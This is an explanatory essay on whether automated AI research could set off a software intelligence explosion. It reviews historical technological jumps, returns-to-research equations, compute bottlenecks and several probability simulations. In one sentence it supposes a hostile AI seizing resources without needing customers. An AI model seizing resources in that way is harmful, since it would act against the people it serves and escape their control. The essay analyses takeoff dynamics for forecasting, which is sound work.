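Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* used the first nuclear reactor as an example of a change in kind. The physicist Enrico Fermi and colleagues built it in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. Each layer slightly raised the average number of new neutrons that every neutron went on to produce. Below one, a chain reaction dies out. Above one, it grows by itself, and in Fermi's pile a value of 1.0006 was enough. One reader objected that Hanson was the debater who resembled Fermi, because he had an established theory that made a definite prediction, while Yudkowsky was warning that some unforeseen event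 might upset it. The objection has force because Fermi could calculate where the threshold lay, and nobody in 2008 could do so for AI. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the same ignorance limits forecasters. A steady trend may show where a measure will be in a year or two without showing what will happen in the world when it gets there.

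A commenter on Sempere's post makes the related complaint that, with enough hindsight, historians can find a smooth curve behind almost anything, including the coronavirus pandemic. The commenter asks whether progress in large ships was "continuous" for the Aztecs. It may matter little to people outside a field that a few specialists had been following the trend.

### Invention and adoption

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on what happens after a new method is invented. Developers have to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little in productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because electric motors made little difference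 until owners redesigned their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

The record of past technologies is good evidence about world output, and it supports steady progress over gradual acceleration. It is weaker evidence about a broad software explosion, because an AI company can use its own systems for its own research without persuading a hospital to adopt them or redesigning a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world. That is true of drugs, but less obviously true of more efficient training methods, which researchers can test on a computer. The record is also weaker evidence about a hostile AI that seized resources, because it would not need willing customers.

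### Which past cases resemble AI?

Hanson himself thinks one class of innovation is lumpy. In Overcoming Bias' *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he distinguishes ordinary innovations from changes in how innovation happens, and counts four such changes: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. Before culture, the largest brains on Earth doubled in size about every 30 million years. The human economy then doubled about every 250,000 years with culture, every thousand with farming and every fifteen with industry. Hanson expects another such change within about 150 years, after which the economy would double every few weeks or months. If the change were equally likely to come at any time in that period, the chance of it coming in any given twenty years would be about 13 percent.

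Four events are a weak basis for a forecast, particularly when the same person chose them and fitted the trend. Hanson also thinks all four improved how innovations spread, whereas automated research would mainly improve how people create them. Still, AI that does research is more like the rise of industry or science than like a longer bridge. Those past changes spread well beyond where they began, and no single village or workshop outgrew the rest of the world within a year, so they are better precedents for a broad acceleration than for foom.

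Accelerating trends can also stop. The size of British warships before the Great Eastern followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years afterward.

Measuring jumps in years creates a further problem for comparisons with AI. The study ignored jumps equal to less than ten years of progress, a reasonable cut-off for bridges. But if the computing needed to train a model of given ability halves every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, ten years of progress is a gain of about 100-million-fold. The atomic bomb was some 2,000 times as powerful for its weight as earlier explosives. A gain of that size in training efficiency would equal about four years of progress, so the study would not have counted it. Its low base rate is therefore weak evidence about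 AI jumps that would be small in years but enormous in effect.

### Why rare jumps count mostly against foom

It is fairer to compare these advances by how many times they multiplied the old record. A project with 1 percent of the world's AI computing would need software about a hundred times as efficient as everyone else's just to match their combined output, assuming that output rises in proportion to computing and efficiency. Six of the ten events in the study multiplied the old record by 25 or less. The superconductor multiplied its record by about 2.7 and the Atlantic flight by about 4. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) reports that the George Washington Bridge added just over 500 metres to a record of 564, which less than doubled it. Apart from the telegraph cables, which were competing with ships, only the atomic bomb multiplied its record more than a hundredfold,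 and the project behind it was one of the largest in history, costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

A small project might instead build its lead gradually, through its own feedback loop. But its rivals would be running similar loops on ninety-nine times as much hardware, so it would need an important idea that they lacked, and would have to keep it secret. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson observes that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each rare. If each had a one in ten chance and the three were independent, they would occur together one time in a thousand. A reader replied that the first two go together, because an AI able to improve itself would be both broadly useful and quick to advance. If they always coincided, the chance would rise to one in a hundred.

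A broad software explosion could happen without any project leaping past the others, and even if secrets leak, provided that progress everywhere speeds up enough. Sharp changes in the rate of progress are also much more common in the record than large, robust jumps. Grace found at least one such change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking, but it suggests that a jump is often the start of faster growth.

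Past technologies are less informative about whether AI research could speed itself up enough for an explosion. In 2018, AI Impacts thought this feedback loop would probably be too weak to dominate, like most feedback loops. It said it would change its mind if a quantitative model, built on the measured relationships between research effort and progress, implied very fast growth.

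## Could AI research speed itself up without new hardware?

Researchers have since built models of the kind AI Impacts asked for in 2018. They start from an equation that economists use to relate research effort to progress, replace the human researchers with AI systems, and work out whether progress then speeds up or slows down. The result depends mainly on the returns to research, *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. The best-known estimates are above 1, but a simple correction for the chips that experiments need brings all of them below 1, and nobody has good data on whether that correction is right.

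### How research effort becomes progress

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI software it reads as follows, with ^ meaning "to the power of":

*rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)*

*A* is software efficiency, or how much AI work a given amount of compute can do. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale.

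The exponent λ (lambda) describes crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them speeds it up by only 41 percent, because they duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's yearly improvement stays the same in absolute terms, so it shrinks as a percentage.

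Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, the percentage by which efficiency improves each year:

*growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β*

With a fixed workforce and a β above zero, the growth rate falls as the software improves. To keep growth steady, the workforce has to grow so that L^λ rises as fast as A^β. Each doubling of the workforce then supports *r* = λ/β doublings of efficiency. If *r* is 2, doubling the workforce doubles efficiency twice.

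### Replacing the researchers

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human researchers do. The size of the workforce then depends on how many copies the available chips can run, which is the amount of compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting *C* × *A* for *L* gives

*growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)*

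If the hardware stays fixed, only *A* changes. Its growth rate rises as *A* rises if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. If they are equal, *A* grows at a constant percentage rate, and if λ is smaller, its growth rate falls. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson built their 2025 analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, around this condition. Both later joined Chan and colleagues, who also use it.

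Under the equation, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. When λ is 1, this factor is 2^(1/*r* − 1). The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* (with λ = 1) | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6, 7.1, 8.5, 10.1 | About 12 years |
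| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0 | About 26 months |

AI does all the research in each of these cases. An *r* of 0.8 still brings a great deal of progress, but that progress slows over time instead of accelerating into an intelligence explosion.

### Estimating r from papers and budgets

The most widely used estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. It covers computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field each year, and output by earlier estimates of how fast the field's software had become more efficient. They used a statistical method that starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it to those that fit the data.

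Their central values for *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 percent interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below it.

Counting papers misses research in other fields that contributes to progress. Language models, for example, depend on residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers, and that idea owes much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would raise *r*, because academic research has grown more slowly than research in AI companies, so the same progress would have come from fewer doublings of effort. Chan and colleagues point out a bias in the opposite direction. Compute grew quickly over the same period, and some software improvements help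 only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, gives large gains only when developers train it with a lot of compute. If compute stopped growing, the same research effort might produce less progress.

The estimate of λ is also hard to believe. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that *r*, the ratio of λ to β, is still roughly right even though there is too little data to estimate each exponent precisely. But the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio. Chan and colleagues used both averages in their 17-month example, in which each doubling took 76 percent as long as the one before. With λ at 1 and the same *r*, each would take 82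 percent as long, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is still hardly gradual.

Ho and Whitfill also used a method that does not rely on papers. They estimated that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. In 2024 the company spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute was 59 percent of the total. Adjusting for staff who don't do research and for pay in shares raises compute to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill averaged the two figures, giving compute two thirds of the weight in research effort and labour one third. This puts *r* at about 0.96, just below the threshold. If software efficiency instead doubled every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimated, the same growth in inputs would put *r*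 at about 1.6, above the threshold.

### More copies or better ones

The models represent AI progress as an increase in the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that AI models used on runs of up to eight hours in one benchmark of AI research tasks. They assume that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems.

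Nobody expects a company that suddenly went from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million to make progress 10,000 times as fast, because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to wait for others. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes. But the equation with λ at 1 does predict a 10,000-fold speedup. The evidence for the equation comes from economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, so its predictions for a ten-thousandfold increase are guesses. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative that limits how much research can happen at once, but it is harder to fit to data. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem in their calculation by starting at the present pace, with no immediate jump from the new workforce.

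The ability of AI systems also matters, not only their number. An unlimited supply of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would not help a research team much. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) calls the standard model a "labour explosion" and considers it roughly a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research time to become smarter. One brilliant researcher may contribute more than any number of mediocre ones, in which case the usual estimates of *r* are too low. But intelligence has plausibly risen more slowly than efficiency, so an *r* that measured output by intelligence might be lower. Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence that would settle this.

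### Experiments need chips

Finding out whether a new training method works usually means trying it, which takes compute. If the number of AI systems doing research grows while the hardware stays fixed, they can design more experiments but have no more machines to run them on.

Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction for this assumes that research effort depends on compute to the power of two thirds and labour to the power of one third, in line with their shares of spending. Under this assumption, doubling the number of AI researchers raises effective research effort by only 26 percent, and *r* falls to a third of its former value. The central estimates drop from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. An explosion would require an uncorrected *r* above 3, which is barely inside the interval for language models and outside the other two.

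The correction assumes a particular degree to which labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which shows how far firms change their mix of two inputs when one becomes more expensive relative to the other. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, and the condition for an explosion is again that *r* exceeds 1. If it is below 1, compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require new ideas to become easier to find as software improves, but if they did, human researchers could set one off by themselves, which seems implausible.

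Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and labour were good substitutes. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so neither input can replace the other.

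The two results differ because the price of an experiment depends on its size. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if they were replacing labour with compute. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment near that size rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted money towards experiments, which suggests that labour can't easily replace them.

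Neither estimate is strong, and both rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu knew the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, when it was one to three, and they applied it to every company and year. That assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, but the second estimate depends on variation in that number. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold that separates the two conclusions, when they changed how they calculated compute prices.

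Even if compute limits how far extra labour can speed up research, that limit may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a standard formula with an elasticity of about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold, enough to fit a year of progress into 12 days. A broad software explosion, as defined at the start, needs only a threefold speed-up that lasts for a year. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and compute, the same formula caps the speed-up at twofold, which is too little. So the size of the elasticity matters, as well as whether it is below 1.

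More efficient software might also relieve the shortage, because it lets the same chips run more experiments. If experiments like today's remain informative as models improve, each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of researchers and the number of experiments. Compute then stops being a special constraint, and the original condition, *r* above 1, applies whatever the elasticity. But if experiments have to keep up with the newest models, greater efficiency doesn't help, because the effective size of the models grows as fast as the effective research budget.

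The dispute therefore depends on whether small experiments predict what will work at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. But small experiments would have understated the value of the transformer. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful improvements they find. They admit that a test at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

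### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Chan and colleagues list other frictions that the basic equation leaves out, including a shortage of data. Text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Developers have avoided this shortage in mathematics and programming by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. The same approach should work for AI research, because a system can change a training method, measure the result and keep what works. It may not work for biology, where checking an idea can take months in a laboratory. An explosion that began in software might therefore produce systems that were superhuman at programming but much less capable in other fields.

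Ho and Whitfill say their estimate of the chance of an explosion could fall if most past software progress turned out to come from better data rather than better algorithms. Such a finding would not rule out an explosion, because AI systems might improve the data themselves, by filtering it or devising new training problems.

Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how much AI research can speed itself up. Suppose AI makes 95 percent of the work behind each advance instantaneous, while people still do the other 5 percent at the old speed. Progress would become 20 times as fast, and could speed up further only if AI took over some of the remaining work. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues showed in July 2026 that automation can overcome such limits if it spreads to the remaining tasks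 quickly enough, but their model allowed hardware to improve as well as software. There are no good measurements of which research tasks will resist automation longest or how much they would slow the rest.

Training also takes time, because runs for leading models can last three months or more and a new model cannot help with research until it has been trained. Developers can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one from scratch. They can also shorten the run with better software. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a 90-day run takes nine days on the same chips, but the resulting model is no more capable than the old method would have produced in 90 days. Developers therefore have to choose how to divide an efficiency gain between faster cycles and better models.

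### Growth that never reaches infinity

Taken literally, the equation predicts infinite progress by a definite date whenever *r* is above 1. In the example with *r* at 1.5, this happens after about 29 months. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Ord found that the conditions required for such an asymptote are stricter than the standard model implies.

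Ord's *r* is easy to misread because it stands for the exponent of *A* in the whole equation for the rate of progress, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio λ/β. Both cross 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ elsewhere. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. For the averages that Chan and colleagues use, the two are almost the same, about 1.39, because β is so close to 1.

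In the standard equation, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this results from the kind of equation economists chose. If the rate of progress were proportional to *A* multiplied by its logarithm, the growth rate would keep rising and *A* would eventually overtake every exponential curve, but *A* would always stay finite. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Few equations produce growth of this kind, so the point would be minor if progress were perfectly continuous.

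But AI systems improve in steps, because one has to be ready before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time each step takes the *generation time*. If every generation takes three months, there are only four steps in a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however quickly the steps grow. Reaching infinity by some date would take infinitely many steps before it, so the generation times would have to shrink quickly enough to add up to a finite total. Generations of 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, each half as long as the last, add up to 2 years. Generations of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

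If the generations shrink quickly enough, adding even a small fixed amount to *A* each time would take it to infinity. Ord's condition is therefore about how quickly the generations shrink, and he thinks real developers are unlikely to meet it. Some feedback loops in AI take seconds, such as redesigning the software that wraps around a model, but these affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research and would soon run out of improvements. Better pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, takes months, and new chip-making machinery can take decades. Each of these loops probably has some minimum length.

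Ord therefore expects an explosion to speed up at first, as AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. Once that time reaches its minimum, progress would settle into very fast but steady exponential growth, then level off as the software approaches some ceiling. That ceiling might be the best that current chips or neural networks can do, which could be far below the limits of intelligence.

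None of this makes a broad software explosion much less likely. Three years of progress at the recent pace amounts to about eight doublings of efficiency. If generation time stayed at three months, four generations could achieve that in a year, provided each was four times as efficient as the last. If it stayed at one month, each generation would need to be only about 1.6 times as efficient as the last. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even with no change in the shape of the curve.

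Ord's results make an explosion harder to recognise while it is happening. Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30 might look like the start of one, but if the rate kept rising by 10 points each time, the curve would never approach an asymptote. Whether a curve approaches one depends on its whole future path, which no one can infer from past data without strong assumptions about the equation. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times, since these would show how much room there was to go faster.

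It is also unknown how far software can improve before it reaches a ceiling. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1. On their central figures, the first 12-month period containing three years' worth of progress would end about 17 months after full automation, when efficiency would have risen about 600-fold. If the returns ran out well before then, AI research would have sped itself up considerably without meeting the definition of an explosion.

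## What probability do simulations give an explosion?

The returns to research, the supply of chips for experiments and the ceiling on software are all uncertain, and any of them could prevent an explosion. Several researchers have therefore assigned each quantity a range and run simulations across the combinations. Their headline probabilities run from 26 percent to about 60 percent. These figures measure different things, and each depends heavily on the assumptions the researchers judged reasonable.

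### Turning ranges into a percentage

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the researcher chooses a range for each uncertain input and decides how likely each value in that range is. A computer picks one value per input at random, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. The estimated probability of an explosion is the share of runs that end in one.

The probability a simulation gives depends partly on the ranges the researcher chooses for its inputs. Suppose an explosion requires only that *r*, the returns to research, exceeds 1, and that *r* follows a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6. Every doubling within that range is then equally likely, so *r* has the same chance of falling between 0.4 and 0.8 as between 0.8 and 1.6. About 58 percent of draws exceed 1. If the researcher had instead chosen 0.3 to 2.7, which also spans a factor of nine, the share would be 45 percent.

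Running more draws would not show which range is right. With 200,000 draws, random variation moves a result near 50 percent by only about 0.2 percentage points, while the small change in the range moved it by 13. The simulation summarizes its inputs precisely, but its result is no more accurate than they are.

### Three years of progress in one

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates AI progress from the point when AI can replace each human researcher in a company with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast. The simulation holds compute fixed from then on and assumes nobody pauses for safety checks or legal advice. It estimates how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so three years of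 AI progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress at that pace.

The simulated probability depends mostly on three inputs. The first is how much faster software progress becomes as soon as AI takes over the research. Answers from five AI researchers in an earlier survey imply about 10 times, or 28 times when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. A simple economic formula gives 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because earlier and weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

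The second input is *r*. They started from 1.4, an estimate for computer vision, and adjusted it five times. They doubled it to 2.8 because better software makes AI systems more capable as well as more numerous, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after a model's main training run. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer exploit ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen before AI takes over. They used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. Each adjustment has a reason, but the sizes of the adjustments are largely their own estimates.

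The third input is the distance to the best possible software, which they call a "massive remaining uncertainty". A human brain uses about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher will take 10^28. Matching the brain would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient. They guess that a further gain of 10^4 to 10^10 is possible, partly because a brain sees very little data for its size. Together, these gains equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. As software approaches this limit, *r* falls to zero.

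In 57 percent of simulation runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in 18 percent, at least ten years do. The paper rounds these figures to 60 and 20 percent and advises trusting no more than the first digit.

The assumed initial speed-up nearly determines the simulated results, and it matters more than the debate about *r* would suggest. At a constant speed, software progress would have to run at six times the recent pace to deliver three years of AI progress in one year, and at 20 times to deliver ten. About 60 percent of the draws start at six times or more, and 17 percent start at 20 times or more. Those shares are almost the same as the simulated results because the feedback loop speeds up some draws and slows down others. Raising the middle value of the initial speed-up from 8 to 15, with an equally wide range, would put 83 percent of draws above the sixfold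 mark.

Forethought also reports two variants of its simulation. In one, software improvements are divided between speeding up training runs and building better models, and the results barely change. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one is then 59 percent, and the chance of fitting in ten years is 32 percent. The ten-year figure rises because this simulation starts earlier, with a higher *r* and more room below the ceiling.

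### Enough researchers, and able ones

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of extra researchers. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this treats having more researchers as a substitute for having better ones.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Improving efficiency alone speeds up the tasks AI can do but leaves the rest dependent on people, while improving capability alone spreads the same limited number of AI researchers over more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

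Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI systems has been doubling about 1.33 times a year and the research staff of leading companies about 1.24 times a year. The efficiency returns are the first growth rate divided by the second, or about 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time, and since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. Long tasks are rarer than short ones, and from the lengths of METR's own test tasks Tadepalli infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do. The formula is

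*capability returns = k × s × g ÷ ((1 − σ) × n)*

Here *g* is the growth rate of the time horizon (1.93 a year, compounded continuously), *n* is the growth rate of research staff (0.86), and *s* is the share of horizon growth that came from software rather than extra compute (0.46). The parameter *k* (1.31) measures how quickly long tasks become rare, and σ (0.61) measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of it on another. The result is 3.45, well above the threshold.

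The inputs to both estimates are uncertain. The value of *k* comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and σ comes from models of the whole economy, since nobody has measured it for AI research. Tadepalli gives each input a range and draws 200,000 combinations.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
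| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. This result is more robust than the 49 percent because it doesn't depend on exactly where either estimate falls relative to 1.

Knowing only the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. Tadepalli pools four estimates of efficiency progress. Three lie between 0.92 and 1.17 a year, but the fourth, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, is 0.09. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the estimate drawn from the falling price of running AI models and divides the rest among the other three. With equal weights, the efficiency returns would be 0.92 instead of 1.07, and the central estimate would no longer imply an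 explosion.

The measure of research input matters almost as much. Tadepalli counts staff but not the chips that experiments need, which leaves out the main reason to doubt that software can improve itself on fixed hardware. Adding compute, as Ho and Whitfill do, would lower the efficiency returns to 0.8, a figure Tadepalli uses only as one end of a range.

### Forecasting by milestones

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, about a fictional AI company that automates its own research. In a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) reasoned from one milestone to the next, without an estimate of *r* for the first step. They assumed that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, meaning an AI that can do the programming of a company's best engineer 30 times as fast and run in many copies. For each later milestone, they estimated how long people would take to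 reach it without AI and with fixed hardware, and how much AI would speed them up.

| Step | Time for people alone (middle estimate) | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | About 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | About 2 months |

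The median forecast puts superintelligence in April 2028, about a year after a superhuman coder arrives, with an 80 percent interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Estimates of how long unaided people would need for the last step range from 2.4 years to a million years.

The evidence for these inputs is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone matched their company's best researcher. They also polled six AI safety researchers on a messaging app. They used three methods to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up research. One gave 417 times, which they thought too high, and they adopted 25, close to what the other two gave. Four professional forecasters they consulted expected the first two steps to take about 18 months in total instead of eight. In December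 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

### A model that its makers adjust

The same group replaced that forecast with the *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), which simulates the path from today to superintelligence and lets compute grow along the way. It gives special weight to "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, because the group expects programming to become so easy that taste and compute for experiments limit progress.

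With Eli Lifland's inputs, superintelligence follows the full automation of coding within a year in 26 percent of runs and within three years in 43 percent. Runaway growth is much less likely in this model than in the earlier forecast. In 38 percent of runs, better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. In the middle case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before.

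Lifland then used his judgement to raise the two probabilities to 30 percent and 60 percent. The larger change reflects factors the model leaves out, mainly AI that designs chips, builds factories and automates the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo reasoned in much the same way and also moved some probability towards faster takeoffs. Commenting separately on the whole model, he said that the intelligence explosion is very poorly understood and that he trusted the model's takeoff speeds less than its date for fully automated coding.

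The inputs have also kept changing. In the project's spring update, Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI would have to reliably complete tasks that take a human one year before it could replace every programmer in a company. The previous estimate was three years, and Kokotajlo lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had been so impressive. Along with faster growth in the time horizon, this moved the forecast date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Such changes can also affect the odds of an explosion. In the December version, 17 percent of all runs had a feedback loop as strong as the one in *AI 2027*, but the share was 35 percent among runs that reached superhuman coding in 2027.

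The summer revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), accounted for the time it takes to train each new model, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. It also estimated the date of automated coding in two new ways, from how much AI speeds up programmers and from AI companies' revenue. Both dates were close to the one estimated from the time horizon. The authors found this encouraging, but they had chosen the inputs to all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

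A third forecaster, who joined for this revision, adjusted the runs directly. To stand in for the automation of hardware, the forecaster gave each run a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, chosen at random. A quarter of the runs also had a minimum of six months, to allow for unforeseen delays. Both changes are sensible, but any probability taken from the adjusted results depends partly on these guesses.

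### Why the percentages don't line up

| Simulation | Starting point | What counts | Left out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI does all AI research | Three years of AI progress in one | Growth in compute | 57% |
| Tadepalli | AI does part of AI research, and never all of it | Progress that keeps accelerating | Compute for experiments | 49% |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | A superhuman coder in March 2027 | Superintelligence within about a year | Growth in compute | About half |
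| AI Futures Project | AI does all the coding | Superintelligence within a year | Automated chip-making, shortages of data | 26%, or 30% after judgement |

The most obvious difference is the starting point. The 57 percent figure applies only once AI does all AI research, so getting an overall probability means multiplying it by the chance that AI gets that far, then allowing for governments or companies that choose to slow down. The *AI Futures Model* starts earlier, at automated coding, so its timeline includes the period in which AI acquires research taste. Its forecasts also now assume that developers go as fast as they technically can.

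The definition of an explosion matters as much. A draw in Davidson and Houlden's simulation can start at 32 times the recent pace, with *r* slightly below 1, and fit three years of progress into one even though progress slows throughout. Tadepalli would not count that as an explosion, but would count some draws that would look like gradual acceleration to anyone living through them. Suppose efficiency doubles every nine months at first, as in Tadepalli's central estimate, and *r* is 1.07. In the standard equation with λ at 1, progress would take about 11 years to triple its initial pace, and efficiency would have to rise about 20-million-fold on the way. A 7 percent drop in *r* during that time would end the acceleration.

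Leaving out compute for experiments makes an explosion look likelier, but leaving out growth in compute makes progress look slower than it would be. Averaging the percentages cannot correct for these omissions.

The four results are not independent. Davidson and Houlden used the same survey of five researchers that *AI 2027* used, and they took three of their estimates of the initial speed-up from *AI 2027*. Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project both extrapolate METR's time horizon. The results can still disagree sharply. By a rough calculation, Davidson and Houlden's model gives only about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the middle forecast for *AI 2027*.

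### Setting 49 percent beside the gradual trajectories

According to Tadepalli, the 49 percent is the share of draws, from ranges meant to span the published evidence, that produce a software intelligence explosion (SIE), and "is not the probability of an SIE." The other 51 percent is not the probability of gradual progress either. The model holds hardware and human staff constant, so progress slows whenever either return is below 1. In reality developers would keep buying chips, and the same returns could lead to gradual acceleration, steady progress or a stall. The model cannot divide the 51 percent among these outcomes.

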